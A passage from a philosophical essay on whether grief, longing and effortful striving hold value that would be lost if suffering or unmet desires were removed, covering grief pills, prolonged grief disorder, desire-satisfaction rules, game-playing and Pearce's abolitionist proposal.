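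A story in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese Daoism, suggests that calm can also come from insight. When Zhuangzi's wife dies, his friend Huizi comes to mourn and finds him drumming on a tub and singing. Huizi is shocked, because she had raised Zhuangzi's children and grown old with him. Zhuangzi says that he grieved at first like anyone else, but then thought back to the time before she was born and saw her birth and death as changes like the passing of the seasons. He stopped wailing because he felt that going on would show he did not understand this.

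If Zhuangzi is right, his grief faded because he saw his situation more clearly, so Moller cannot treat every quick recovery as a failure to see what was lost. This defence applies less well to most resilient people, who recover by getting used to the loss rather than by reflecting on death as part of nature. One can also accept everything Zhuangzi says about death in general and still feel that it leaves out the loss of his wife in particular.

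### The Super-resilient and the Sub-resilient

Moller invents a people called the Super-resilient for readers who care about neither importance nor insight. They love their husbands and wives and would make great sacrifices for them. When one of them dies, the survivor shrugs, checks what is on television and may remarry within weeks. Most people find this troubling. If they are right, there is a reason to object to resilience, whether or not Moller has identified it correctly.

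As with the experience machine, readers may not fully accept the story's terms, and may still suspect that the Super-resilient never loved anyone. But the story is at least a fair picture of where a policy of removing grief would end, since a Super-resilient widower would presumably answer 8 throughout.

Moller also imagines the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour. Nobody would want to live like them, so a critic might reply that human beings are lucky to be in the middle and have nothing to regret. Courage, after all, lies between cowardice and rashness, and brave people don't regret missing the benefits of cowardice. Moller instead compares resilience to the way most people care far more about their own children than about strangers. They may be right not to treat everyone alike, since they would then lose what is special about a family, but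 they can still regret that strangers' suffering moves them so little. He thinks we can regret our resilience in the same way, because the Sub-resilient see something true about what they have lost, even though their lives are unbearable.

Moller claims only that we have reasons to regret our resilience, and he accepts that other considerations may outweigh them. He doesn't say that resilience is bad overall or recommend any change in how people grieve. He also accepts that the Adaptive Theory may be true and that most people might not, on balance, want to be much less resilient than they are. So one can agree with him and still think that the second widower is better off, though by less than 4 WELLBYs would suggest.

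### Grief and self-knowledge

Cholbi agrees with Moller that insight is at stake, but thinks Moller misunderstands grief. On Cholbi's account, grief is a process of paying attention to something whose significance is not yet clear, rather than a single perception of loss. A grieving person may be sad, angry, anxious and even joyful, and as Wittgenstein noticed, it sounds odd to say that someone felt intense grief for a moment. After a friend died, Saint Augustine looked for him everywhere and hated every place because his friend was not there, yet took delight in his own tears.

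On Cholbi's account, these feelings are all about a relationship that can no longer go on as before. C. S. Lewis, writing about his wife's death, compared bereavement to the next figure in a dance. The survivor has to work out how to relate to someone who cannot answer, forgive or share a plan. Because people understand themselves partly through those they love, working this out also leads them to examine their own lives. Cholbi imagines a doctor who went into medicine because a parent was a doctor. When that parent dies, she may realise that she was seeking an approval she can no longer win, that she made a good choice for bad reasons, or that medicine is a nobler profession than she had thought.

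On this view, a quick recovery is regrettable only if it ends the grieving before the person has learned anything. Cholbi sees no regular connection between how much people suffer and how much they learn. Someone who had an open and mature relationship with the dead person may need to do little more than miss them, while someone who suffers for years may learn nothing. He also says that people who fail to gain this knowledge have lives that are less good than they could have been, but are not in a bad state.

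Cholbi values grief mainly for its effects, which raises the question of whether something less painful would work as well. He accepts that a divorce or an estrangement can teach people similar things, though neither is an attractive substitute. A long conversation with a friend might be a better one. He would presumably answer that few people examine their lives so thoroughly unless something forces them to, and that grief holds their attention as conversation rarely does. That is plausible, but it is a claim about human psychology that he supports with examples and not measurements. He also assumes that self-knowledge is good for people, and says that philosophers have written surprisingly little about why.

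### Loyalty to the dead

Some people also refuse to recover because recovering feels like leaving someone behind. In Robert Frost's poem "Home Burial", a mother cannot forgive her husband for returning to everyday concerns soon after their child's death. C. S. Lewis was ashamed when he began to feel better, and for a while he saw his recovery as a kind of desertion.

Preston-Roedder and Preston-Roedder argue that grief has constitutive value because it is part of being loyal. Part of being a good husband is to share his wife's projects, to be sad at her misfortunes and to be present when she needs him, at least in thought. Death is usually among the worst things that can happen to her, so if he is cheerful and busy within weeks, he seems to have abandoned her.

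They accept that long grief can be a form of loyalty, but deny that it is the only form or the best. Julia Martinez, a resilient student, would choose a quiet time, close her door and look through photographs of her dead father. Others open the business they had planned with a husband or wife, or volunteer for a charity the dead person supported. Someone who does such things may think about the dead person as much as someone who cannot get out of bed, and the main difference is which memories each dwells on. They say this comparison holds only if the resilient person gives the dead similar attention for a similar time. They also limit their discussion to Western readers, because in many other countries people care more about whether the bereaved perform the rituals of mourning than about how sad they feel.

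The authors answer these arguments but are still somewhat uneasy about recovering in two or three months. They think this is partly because people have to decide how much attention is enough, which is harder when there is no custom to follow.

Their argument changes what we need to know about the second widower. If he thinks about his wife, keeps up what they began together and has understood what her death means for him, it is hard to say that he has failed her or himself. The only objection left is that he ought to have been sad because her death was sad. If he has done none of these things, he has lost a good deal that has nothing to do with pain. We can't tell from his answers of 8 which is true.

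### Menand's pill

Would it be wrong to turn the first widower into the second? Menand (2010) proposed a test in *Head Case*, an essay on psychiatry for *The New Yorker*. In a passage that Big Think reprints, he imagines a pill that relieves the physical pain of bereavement, such as sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite, without weakening anyone's love for the dead or memory of them. He assumes that grief would lift by itself after six months, and asks whether people would take the pill today to feel as they will feel then anyway. He guesses that most would refuse, but cites no survey. Raising the first widower's rating from 3 to 5 for his first six months would be worth 1 WELLBY.

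One explanation of the refusal is pharmacological Calvinism, the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman's term for the belief that happiness is worth nothing unless people have worked for it. Menand finds this belief unconvincing, since nobody thinks less of naturally fearless people for never having had to master their fears. He suggests two other reasons for refusing. People may believe that bereavement serves a purpose for them, or they may not want to be the kind of person who feels no deep sorrow when someone they love dies. Overcoming Bias' *Soothing the Sad Savage* overlooks these reasons when it unfairly accuses him of being unable to imagine any except a religious desire to suffer.

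Menand describes two pills, which makes the case less clear than it looks. One restores sleep and appetite and stops the weeping. A widower who took it could still be very sad, and none of the arguments for grief gives him much reason to refuse it. His sleeplessness is not part of his love for his wife, and he would probably think about her more clearly after a night's rest. The other pill makes him feel now as he would otherwise feel in six months, so it also removes much of the sadness. If Moller is right, the widower would then lose some of his ability to take in what has happened.

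A defender of the stronger pill can point out that the widower's grief will be gone in six months anyway, but what he does in those months may matter. If grief is a process of working out how to live with a loss, the pill would give him the feelings of someone who has finished that process without his having gone through it. This is a much stronger reason to refuse the pill on the day of the funeral than five months later. It also applies only if the pill removes his attention to his wife along with the pain. If he would still think about her, stay loyal to her and learn what he would have learned by grieving, the only objection left is that his feelings would not fit his loss. Someone could reasonably refuse the pill for that reason, or take it because they have young children to look after. Someone who wants to abolish suffering might propose a third option, a grief that lowers a person's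 mood without ever making it unpleasant.

### Prolonged grief disorder

Doctors already treat some grief as an illness. Both main diagnostic manuals, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) and the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), now include prolonged grief disorder. Its symptoms include persistent longing for the dead person, intense emotional pain and difficulty with daily life. A doctor can diagnose it six months after the death under the ICD and a year after under the DSM. Habib (2025), in *The Pill That Promises to Cure Grief*, adds that the DSM allows the diagnosis after six months for children and adolescents, and makes an exception for people whose culture expects longer mourning. Neither manual would allow a diagnosis during the first widower's worst six months.

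Spicer (2024), in *Eye Movement Desensitisation and Reprocessing (EMDR) therapy for prolonged grief*, estimates that 7–10% of bereaved people have prolonged grief disorder, while Habib reports a figure as low as 3.3%. People with the disorder are at risk of suicidal thoughts and heart attacks. The medical case for treating them is straightforward because they are suffering and cannot live normally, and treatment might help.

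Cholbi (2024), in *The Medicalization of Grief*, sets out a case against diagnosing grief as a disorder, though he leaves the final judgement to his readers. Bereaved people who develop depression or insomnia can be treated for those conditions without a diagnosis of disordered grief, just as people who become depressed after losing their jobs can be treated without a diagnosis of unemployment disorder. He worries that the label would affect other grieving people, who are often bewildered and look for a standard to judge themselves by. Many have tried to fit themselves to Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages, from denial to acceptance, although few people grieve in that order. A medical standard of healthy grief would have more authority and might mislead them more. It might also replace ordinary sympathy with sympathy for a patient, which some people would find demeaning.

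Cholbi's remaining argument applies to wellbeing scores as well as to psychiatry. Doctors judge a disorder by the distress and disability it causes while it lasts. Cholbi objects that this treats a life as a series of separate moments and ignores what a bad year contributes to the whole. The WELLBY total also adds up separate periods, but it does include later benefits that raise a person's ratings. If grief made the first widower wiser and he rated his life at 9 instead of 8 from the third year on, he would make up his loss in four years, leaving aside any discount for later years. The total omits only benefits that never affect his ratings. Self-knowledge may well be one of them, since people who understand themselves better are not always more satisfied.

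The argument is also stronger for ordinary grief than for the grief that the diagnostic manuals describe. Someone who still cannot work or see friends after several years may long ago have learned whatever they could from grief. Habib reports that Kara Thieleman, a grief researcher at Arizona State University, takes the opposing view that a parent who loses a child in a traumatic way might meet all the criteria and still be grieving naturally. She may be right, but a natural response can still be harmful. Even a mother whose grief fits her loss completely can have good reason to want it to ease.

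### The naltrexone trials

Researchers have tried to develop a drug for prolonged grief, and the best-known candidate, naltrexone, is very different from Menand's pill. It is used to treat alcohol and opioid dependence. Gang, Kocsis and colleagues (2021) published a plan to test it in *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*. Citing evidence that prolonged grief involves the brain's reward circuits, they proposed that it resembles an addiction, in which the bereaved person craves the person who died. They planned to give 48 people either 50 mg of naltrexone or a placebo for eight weeks, and to measure their symptoms and how close they felt to other people.

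The researchers had good reason to measure closeness. Naltrexone blocks the body's own opioids, which play a part in social bonding, and Thieleman told Habib that there was no reason to expect it to affect only the bond with the dead. *Impairing Social Connectedness*, a critique of the trial, argues that the treatment demeans the relationship between the bereaved and the person they loved, and cuts the bereaved off from people who could help them. A drug that reduced pain by weakening attachment would remove some of the love along with the grief. Menand stipulated that his pill would not do this, but drug developers cannot simply assume the same of theirs.

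The trial enrolled only nine people, too few to show much about whether naltrexone works or what it does to people's attachments. The researchers ended it early because they could not recruit enough participants, according to its registry entry, *Naltrexone Treatment for Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)*. The study ended in October 2023 and its results were posted in August 2024, according to Syfrah, which reproduces registry data. A second trial, at Texas Tech University, also ended early, with seven participants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder (NPGD)*. Trials fail to recruit for many reasons, so these numbers are no evidence that bereaved people would rather keep their grief.

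*Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, a review of the diagnosis, describes a large placebo-controlled trial of the antidepressant citalopram. The drug did not reduce the symptoms of prolonged grief, although it may have eased depression when patients also received cognitive behavioural therapy.

Some therapists take an approach almost opposite to that of a grief pill. Marney Thompson, who directs bereavement services at a hospice in British Columbia, described to Habib a therapy that Katherine Shear developed for prolonged grief. One mother had told Thompson that she was terrified of letting any grief in, because it felt like a black hole she would never climb out of. The therapy helps such people approach the loss for short periods, with a guide, and then come back out. It aims to help them live with grief, not to cure it. A person can therefore hope for relief from the worst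 of the pain while giving the dead more attention than before.

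## Longing and striving: what is lost when every desire is met or removed

A widower who longs for his wife wants something nobody can give him. Most longing is less hopeless. An emigrant may long for a home she could visit next year, and a violin student may strive towards a concerto she will one day play well. All three would stop longing or striving if there were no gap between what they want and what they have. Yet anyone who tries to maximise the satisfaction of desires is aiming for a life without such gaps.

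*Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, by Zinke, explains that we can satisfy people's preferences by changing the world or by changing the preferences. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, we can fetch her an apple or make her prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, we can feed him or make him want to die. Preference utilitarians, who think the right action is the one that best satisfies preferences, have no reason in principle to favour changing the world.

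Meeting a desire and removing it can cause different losses. An emigrant who goes home loses nothing when the longing ends, but one who takes a drug and stops caring about home may lose a good deal. For the violinist, the greater danger is getting her wish at once, because she would then be able to play the concerto without ever having learned it.

### Ten desires or two

One woman has ten equally strong desires, seven of which are satisfied. Another has two desires, both satisfied. A desire theory alone does not determine which woman is better off. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, sets out four rules for combining a person's desires into a level of welfare. In the formulas below, D is the strength of each desire and S is how far it is satisfied, from 0 to 1.

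| Rule | Formula | Ten desires, seven satisfied | Two desires, both satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount satisfied | Σ D·S | 7 | 2 |
| Share satisfied | Σ D·S / Σ D | 0.7 | 1 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | Σ D·(2S − 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Frustration only | −Σ D·(1 − S) | −3 | 0 |

The smaller life scores higher on two of the rules and lower on the other two. The rules also differ in how they value removing a desire. If the first woman gets one of the three things she lacks, her share of satisfied desires rises from 0.7 to 0.8. If she instead takes a pill that stops her wanting it, her share rises to 7/9, or about 0.78, which is nearly as good. When we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, the pill raises her score from 4 to 5, while getting what she wants raises it to 6. When only frustration counts, the two are equally good.

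Hemmerich tests the rules on Anna, who is so depressed that her only remaining desire is to lie in bed all day, which she does. By the share rule and the frustration rule, her life could not be better. The other two rules give her a low positive score, which is more believable but still seems generous. A contented hermit with one satisfied desire would score the same as Anna on every rule, although most people would think the hermit much better off.

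Hemmerich's other test concerns Beth, a prisoner who longs to be free. She could escape through a tunnel and would probably succeed, or she could take a pill that is certain to end her wish for freedom. If only frustration counts, she should take the pill, because it does as much good as escaping and cannot fail. Hemmerich finds this absurd and says that the other rules avoid it, but two of them do so only while her chances of escape are good. Suppose that Beth has the ten desires above, that freedom is one of the three she lacks, and that a failed attempt would leave her no worse off. Under the share rule, she should take the pill if the tunnel has less than about a 78% chance of success. Under the rule that subtracts frustrated desires, she should take it if the chance is below one half. Under the rule that counts only satisfied desires, the pill is never the better choice.

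### Whether a new satisfied desire does any good

The frustration rule is harder to dismiss than Beth's case suggests, because it follows from a plausible thought about new desires. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. In his best-known example, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that the tree were red. Kate now has one more satisfied desire, but it is hard to believe that anyone has done her a favour. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's conclusion: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

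Parfit's imaginary drug, which produces a strong craving every morning and satisfies it at once, supports the same conclusion. If we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, the addict gains 365 satisfied desires a year, which outweigh her weaker wish not to be an addict. Antifrustrationists say the cravings add nothing and the frustrated wish makes her slightly worse off, which sounds right. Parfit considered the simpler solution of ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. But someone in agony would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, and that desire surely matters. He therefore counted only global desires.

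Chris Heathwood, a philosopher who defends desire theories, doubts that Parfit's addiction case makes sense. If someone strongly wants an injection, and knows she is getting it and still wants it as it happens, it is hard to see how she could feel no pleasure. If she does enjoy it, and it never harms her or runs out, her "addiction" is much like a fondness for morning coffee. This is a good reply to Parfit, who explained pleasure in terms of wanting an experience. It doesn't help with Kate, because she may never see the tree.

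A serious drawback of antifrustrationism is that nobody's score can rise above zero, because satisfied desires add nothing and frustrated ones subtract something. Even a splendid life with one small disappointment falls below zero. According to Hemmerich, Fehige accepts that such a life is not worth living. Peter Singer, who once tentatively held a similar view, suggested setting the zero point lower, so that a life with some frustration would count as neutral, but he admitted that this was ad hoc.

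Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, separates the thought behind Kate's case from the frustration rule. He takes from Brian Barry the idea that we should satisfy the desires people have and be neutral about giving them new ones that are already satisfied. Making someone want what she will get anyway looks like cheating, like making a belief true by rearranging the world to match it. Dietz quotes Connie Rosati, who says of a person whose desires come from hypnosis or brain surgery that the things she now wants don't suit her, and that "she has been made to fit them". This would explain what is wrong with Beth's pill, which does nothing to satisfy her desire to be free.

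But new desires often seem to improve a life. People are grateful to the friend who introduced them to a hobby, and someone who cares about almost nothing is missing a great deal. Dietz adds the example of a heartbroken lover who currently wants nothing from the future. If he dies tonight, he loses years of things he would have come to want, and it is strange to say that this loss doesn't matter. A new desire is also hard to discount once someone has it. If a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, buying her the book benefits her, even if the hypnosis did not. Dietz finds no version of Barry's view that avoids all these difficulties.

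Coming to want a new hobby probably differs from Kate's coming to want a red tree because of what each desire is for. A new hobby brings pleasure, skill and company, while a red tree brings Kate nothing. Anyone who explains the difference this way has begun to judge desires by their objects, as objective-list theorists do.

None of the rules in the table protects a person from an optimiser. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that first deletes all of someone's unsatisfied desires and then gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the machine would make her passionately want that to be true. The woman with ten desires would lose the three that make her restless and gain as many trivial ones as her mind could hold. Depending on the rule, an optimiser might skip one of these steps, but no rule gives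 it a reason to leave her as she was. A strong desire that nobody interfere with her desires would not help, because the machine can remove it first.

### Learning to want less

Desires also shrink without any machine. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster named this after the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A desire that has shrunk or shifted to fit what is available is called an adaptive preference. The economist Amartya Sen thought such preferences made satisfaction a poor guide to how well deprived people are living, since a person with no hope of anything better may learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen did not think the widows were healthier. They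 belonged to one of the most deprived groups in the country, and had probably stopped thinking of their health as something to complain about.

If Sen is right, a government could satisfy more desires by leaving such women as they are than by telling them what they lack. Teaching a widow that she could have medicine would make her want it, and by the frustration rule that would harm her unless the medicine arrived.

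Desires that have changed to suit someone's circumstances are not always suspect. A climber who loses the use of her legs may stop wanting to climb and come to love sailing, and telling her that her satisfaction is not real would be insulting. Zinke gives the example of a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Since lessons won't help, a loving parent might encourage her to take up painting. Zinke suggests satisfying people's existing desires where possible and changing them only where it is not. This principle fits both the singer, whose desire could not be met, and the widows, whom medicine could have reached. However, Zinke admits that a preference utilitarian cannot justify it. The reasons for it concern a person's autonomy or identity, and a preference utilitarian values only satisfaction.

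Elster distinguished the fox, whose wants change without his noticing, from people who deliberately train themselves to want less. The Stoics are the best-known Western example of such people. Epictetus, who had been a slave, advised his students to wish for things to happen as they do happen. This sounds very much like the preference adjustment machine, but his reason was different. The Stoics thought that virtue was the only real good, so people who crave wealth or fame are mistaken about what is worth wanting. Someone who corrects this mistake is satisfied because she understands her life better, and Beth's pill gives her no such understanding.

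Stoics also went on acting in the world. Cicero's account of their ethics compares the wise person to an archer who does everything he can to hit the target. His aim is to shoot well, and his happiness doesn't depend on whether he hits it. Buddhists make a similar distinction. The second of the Buddha's four noble truths is that suffering arises from craving, but the tradition has a separate word, *chanda*, for the wish to act, which can be wholesome. The Buddha spent decades teaching after his enlightenment, so wanting less in this sense does not mean doing nothing, as it does for Anna.

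This is a strong case for giving up many desires, especially for status and possessions, but it is less convincing about other people. Epictetus told his students to remind themselves, when they kissed a child, that the child was mortal, so that they would not be distressed if the child died. A parent might follow this advice to love the child more attentively while there is time. But if she follows it so well that she would not miss the child, she seems to have made the same bargain as the Super-resilient, who love their husbands and wives but shrug at their deaths.

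### Judging one's life to be perfect

If the life satisfaction theory is true, a person who wants a perfect life may not need to change any particular desire, because she need only judge her life by a standard it already meets. This is Plant's automaximisation objection, which *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) develops under the name of whimsicality. Yesterday you decided that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have done, so on this theory your life could not have been better. If you decide today that all that matters is being King of England, your life could not be worse, even though nothing else has changed.

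Some defenders of the theory limit which judgements count. L. W. Sumner requires them to be informed and autonomous, so a man who is satisfied only because he doesn't know his wife is unfaithful is not doing well. Plant replies that this excludes very little, since someone can be fully informed, free from manipulation and satisfied with her life because Paris is the capital of France. Also limiting what people may care about would undermine the theory's main attraction, that each person is the authority on her own life.

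One might also reply that people probably cannot believe at will that their lives are perfect, just as they cannot believe at will that it is raining. Plant says that practical difficulty does not defend a theory about what welfare is, and he thinks that judging one's life perfect would take only a small effort. That last claim seems wrong, since most people who tell themselves that their lives are perfect go on wanting a better job. But an optimiser need not rely on willpower. A drug, or years of being told to expect little, might produce the judgement in someone who could never reach it alone, and the theory would count her life as perfect.

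Plant argues that hedonism is safer because people cannot become happy merely by wishing it. That is true, but a drug that produced pleasure directly would raise the same problem for hedonism, so on this point the two theories differ mainly in how easily someone can reach the maximum.

### What longing is

Longing is a lasting desire that matters to a person's idea of her life, and she feels the absence of its object even while she enjoys thinking about it. A person can want a sandwich without longing for one. Unlike hope, longing does not require believing that the thing is possible, so a widower can long for his wife without any hope of seeing her. Longing also need not be directed at the past, as nostalgia is, since people can long for a child they have never had.

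The psychologists Susanne Scheibe, Alexandra Freund and Paul Baltes tried to measure this kind of longing, called *Sehnsucht* in German, in *Toward a Developmental Psychology of Sehnsucht* (2007). They asked 299 adults aged 19 to 81 to name their most important life longings and answer questions about them. The answers fitted six features the researchers had proposed in advance: an idea of a perfect life, a sense that one's actual life is incomplete, thoughts that span past, present and future, bittersweet feelings, reflection on how one's life has gone, and objects that stand for something larger than themselves. Someone who longs for a house by the sea, for instance, may really want the peace she associates with it. Participants also said their longings gave them a sense of direction and helped them live with what they could not have.

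People who longed often and intensely had lower wellbeing. The researchers questioned people only once, so the results don't show whether longing made people unhappy or unhappy people had more to long for. The link was also weaker among people who felt in control of their longing and could turn to it or set it aside. Someone who wants to raise wellbeing scores might therefore be able to do so by helping people manage their longings, without reducing them.

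A later study of 168 middle-aged women without children, by Dana Kotter-Grühn and colleagues, found that for some of them the wish for a child had changed from a goal they pursued into a longing. This longing went with higher wellbeing only among women who felt in control of it and had not managed to move on to other goals. Longing may therefore be a second-best way to hold on to something important that a person can neither get nor let go. This is only modest support for the value of longing, and the evidence is again correlational.

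It would be odd to object to granting these women's wish. When a woman who has longed for a child for ten years has one, nobody tells her that she has lost a valuable longing. Most longing seems to matter because the person cares about its object, so getting the object leaves nothing to regret, except perhaps losing the pleasure of anticipation.

In his memoir *Surprised by Joy* (1955), C. S. Lewis described childhood moments of intense longing, which he called "an unsatisfied desire which is itself more desirable than any other satisfaction". He spent years looking for its object in books, music and landscapes, but none of them was what he had wanted. He eventually decided that the object was God. A reader who doesn't share his faith may conclude that the longing had no object and that the experience was simply beautiful. A hedonist could accept that explanation, since bittersweet experiences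 can be pleasant overall.

Removing a longing is different from satisfying it. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with strangers for friends and a career that bores you. If you accept, you can never see your family or friends again, but a complacency pill will gradually make you want the new life and stop longing for the old one. Because the pill works so well, the new life will satisfy far more of your desires than the old one would.

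Heathwood believes that you would be better off accepting. He judges each life by the desires you would have while living it, since otherwise a person with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine could never benefit from discovering that she loves it. Yet he would decline the offer himself and doesn't think declining is irrational, though he leaves open what makes it rational. Perhaps it is rational because he loves particular people, and loving them partly consists in wanting to be with them, rather than merely wanting pleasant company. If so, the pill removes some of the love along with the longing, and the person who wakes up satisfied in the new city has not got what he wanted. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* notes that such manipulation makes someone worse off on views that favour satisfying people's existing preferences over creating new, satisfied ones.

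Longing need not last as long as love. A parent whose daughter has moved abroad may miss her badly for a year and then only on birthdays, without loving her any less. It would be troubling, though, if the parent could not miss her at all.

### Why difficulty might matter

Longing may be worth keeping mostly for the sake of its object, but people often choose a goal for the sake of striving towards it. A climber could reach the summit by helicopter and see the same view. She turns down the ride because she wants to climb the mountain, and putting her at the top would not satisfy that desire.

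In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers want the ball in the hole, and the easiest way to get it there is to carry it. The rules forbid that, and golfers accept them because doing so makes golf possible. Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply every good instantly, people have no psychological troubles, and scientists have discovered everything, so work has no purpose. He argued that the inhabitants would spend their time playing games, and that this is therefore the ideal of human existence.

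Suits imagines two inhabitants of his utopia who find leisure dull. John Striver wants to build houses, although anyone can have a house by wishing for one, and William Seeker wants to solve scientific problems whose answers are already in the computers. Suits lets them do so. Striver rejects the easier way of getting a house so that he can build one, which makes his carpentry a game, and Seeker's science is a game for the same reason.

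In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently produces some result. A process is difficult if it requires enough intense effort from the person doing it. Tying one's shoes is not an achievement for most adults, but it may be one for someone recovering from a stroke. Bradford thinks effort is valuable because it exercises the will, which she counts among the central human capacities. On this perfectionist view, an achievement can have some value even if its result is worthless. Counting blades of grass is a poor way to spend a life, but someone who found it extremely hard and did it well would have achieved something.

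Critics object that great work is sometimes easy. If Mozart wrote a symphony without effort, it would be strange to deny that it was an achievement. Bradford can reply that years of practice made the writing easy, but this reply is weaker the more gifted we imagine him to be. Adding difficulty also probably doesn't always add value. A surgeon who operated with one hand behind her back would deserve blame, and we would not admire a painter more for holding the brush between his toes when he could use his fingers. Perhaps effort matters when the task requires it or when the effort is the point, as it is for the climber. This weaker claim is more plausible, and it still explains what the violinist loses when she wakes up able to play.

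There is evidence that people value effort in practice. People usually avoid effort but also value things more because of it, which the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola call the effort paradox. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found that people who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of 78 cents to keep it, while others bid an average of 48 cents for the same box ready assembled. The effect disappeared when people took apart what they had built or failed to finish it.

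These results show less about welfare than they seem to. The builders may have been proud of the box, or may have wanted to feel that they had not wasted their time. Either way, putting a higher price on a box does not show that a life with more effort in it is better. The unfinished boxes are more interesting, because if people valued effort for its own sake, they should have valued it even when they did not finish the box, and they did not.

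### Whether chosen obstacles can replace real need

Suits was not sure that his utopia would last. At the end of the book, its inhabitants begin to feel that life is not worth living if it is only a game. Strivers persuade themselves that houses built by people are worth more than houses made by computers, and Seekers persuade themselves that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Later they outlaw the computers, because they want their work to matter and not just be a game with invented rules.

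In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes people who play in order to win from those who try to win in order to enjoy the struggle, which he calls striving play. A striving player has to want to win while she plays, or the game is no fun, but she takes on that desire only for the game. Nguyen's clearest example is a party game such as Twister, where the best part is falling over, but it is funny only if everyone was trying not to. Similarly, someone who plays a board game with her husband may refuse to read a strategy guide because she would then win every time and spoil the contest.

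Striving play resembles the Stoic archer's attitude, since the player tries hard for something and can lose without much regret. It also shows that a gap between what people want and what they have can be worth creating. A machine that gave the player every victory would ruin her evening, and so would one that removed her wish to win. (Nguyen is much less cheerful about scores outside games, where people often forget that they can put the goal down.)

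But games may not be able to replace everything. In one experiment by Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang, students who had finished a questionnaire could hand it in nearby and then wait, or walk to a more distant place and back. They received a sweet either way. About a third walked when both places offered the same sweet, but well over half did when the sweets were different, though equally popular. Those who walked felt better than those who waited. The researchers concluded that people like to be busy but want a reason for it, and that even a very poor reason will do. This is mildly encouraging for Suits's utopia, although a fifteen-minute walk is very different from a career.

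In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. They would lose more than paid work. They would have no need to exercise for their health, because a pill would work better, and parents might find that a machine was better at bringing up their children. Even hobbies would lose part of their point if people could have the skill, the result and the enjoyment without practising.

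Bostrom does not think such lives would be empty. People could have great pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and adopt artificial purposes, as players do in games. Some purposes that nobody had to invent might also remain, because who does a task can be part of what someone else wants. If a man promised his grandmother that he would tend her grave himself, a machine cannot keep the promise for him. A friend may want a birthday song from you in particular, even if you sing badly.

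The reasons games give people to strive are real, but small beside curing a disease or feeding a family. A doctor who works through an epidemic has a purpose that no game could give her, because people will die if she fails. If medicine abolished disease, she would lose this purpose and might reasonably regret it. Still, she could hardly wish for people to stay ill so that she could go on treating them. Her work matters because patients need it, and its aim is to end that need. A loss like this can be worth regretting without giving anyone a reason to prevent it.

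Chosen obstacles can therefore preserve effort, skill and many achievements, but not the importance that comes from other people's need. Anyone who thinks this importance is part of a good life has to accept that a better world would contain less of it. They can still object to an optimiser that removes the need for effort where no one was in need, for example by playing the concerto, climbing the mountain or writing the wedding speech for someone who wanted to do it herself.

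### Whether striving has to hurt

Effort is usually somewhat unpleasant. Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld combined 170 studies of mental effort in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (2024) and found that the more effort a task took, the more frustrated and stressed people felt. This held across many kinds of tasks and people. So a defence of striving cannot depend on people enjoying all of it.

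However, an unsatisfied desire need not be painful. Someone halfway through a good crossword does not yet have what she wants, but she may be entirely happy. Under the frustration rule, her unfinished crossword counts against her in the same way as Beth's imprisonment, apart from how strongly each desire is felt. This is a reason to doubt the rule and to avoid treating every unsatisfied desire as a form of suffering. Abolishing frustrated desires would require finishing her crossword or removing her wish to finish it, which abolishing suffering would not.

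Striving seems to require the possibility of failure. If a climber knew that something would lift her to the top whenever she slipped, she might still get exercise, but she would not be attempting very much. Some disappointment is fitting when a person fails at a goal that matters. A chess player who loses a tournament she has prepared for all year has reason to be disappointed, though not to be miserable for months.

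Fatigue is a harder case, because a climber's exhaustion might be part of her achievement or only the usual sign of effort. Bradford's account requires intense effort, but intense effort may not have to feel bad. A runner absorbed in a race may be working as hard as she can and barely notice that her legs hurt. A drug that removed only the soreness would leave her with the same distance to run, at the same pace and with the same risk of losing. If the drug also made running easy, it would take away some of what she had trained for. Whether a drug could remove the soreness without making running easy depends partly on whether people would keep trying if nothing hurt.

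## The proposal to abolish suffering

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, David Pearce (1995), a British philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, proposed using biotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel. He thinks people would try harder if nothing hurt. He expected the project to take about a thousand years, and predicted that the world's last unpleasant experience would be "a precisely dateable event". He has defended the plan ever since, and it remains the best-known version of abolitionism about suffering.

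### Electrodes, drugs and genes

*Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Pearce and Raal, 2025) discusses three routes to a world without suffering. The crudest is wireheading, which stimulates the brain's reward system directly with electrodes. Rats that can stimulate themselves this way by pressing a lever do so until they collapse from exhaustion, and they hardly seem to lose interest in the effect. Pearce accepts that most people find the idea repulsive because it makes a mockery of relationships and culture.

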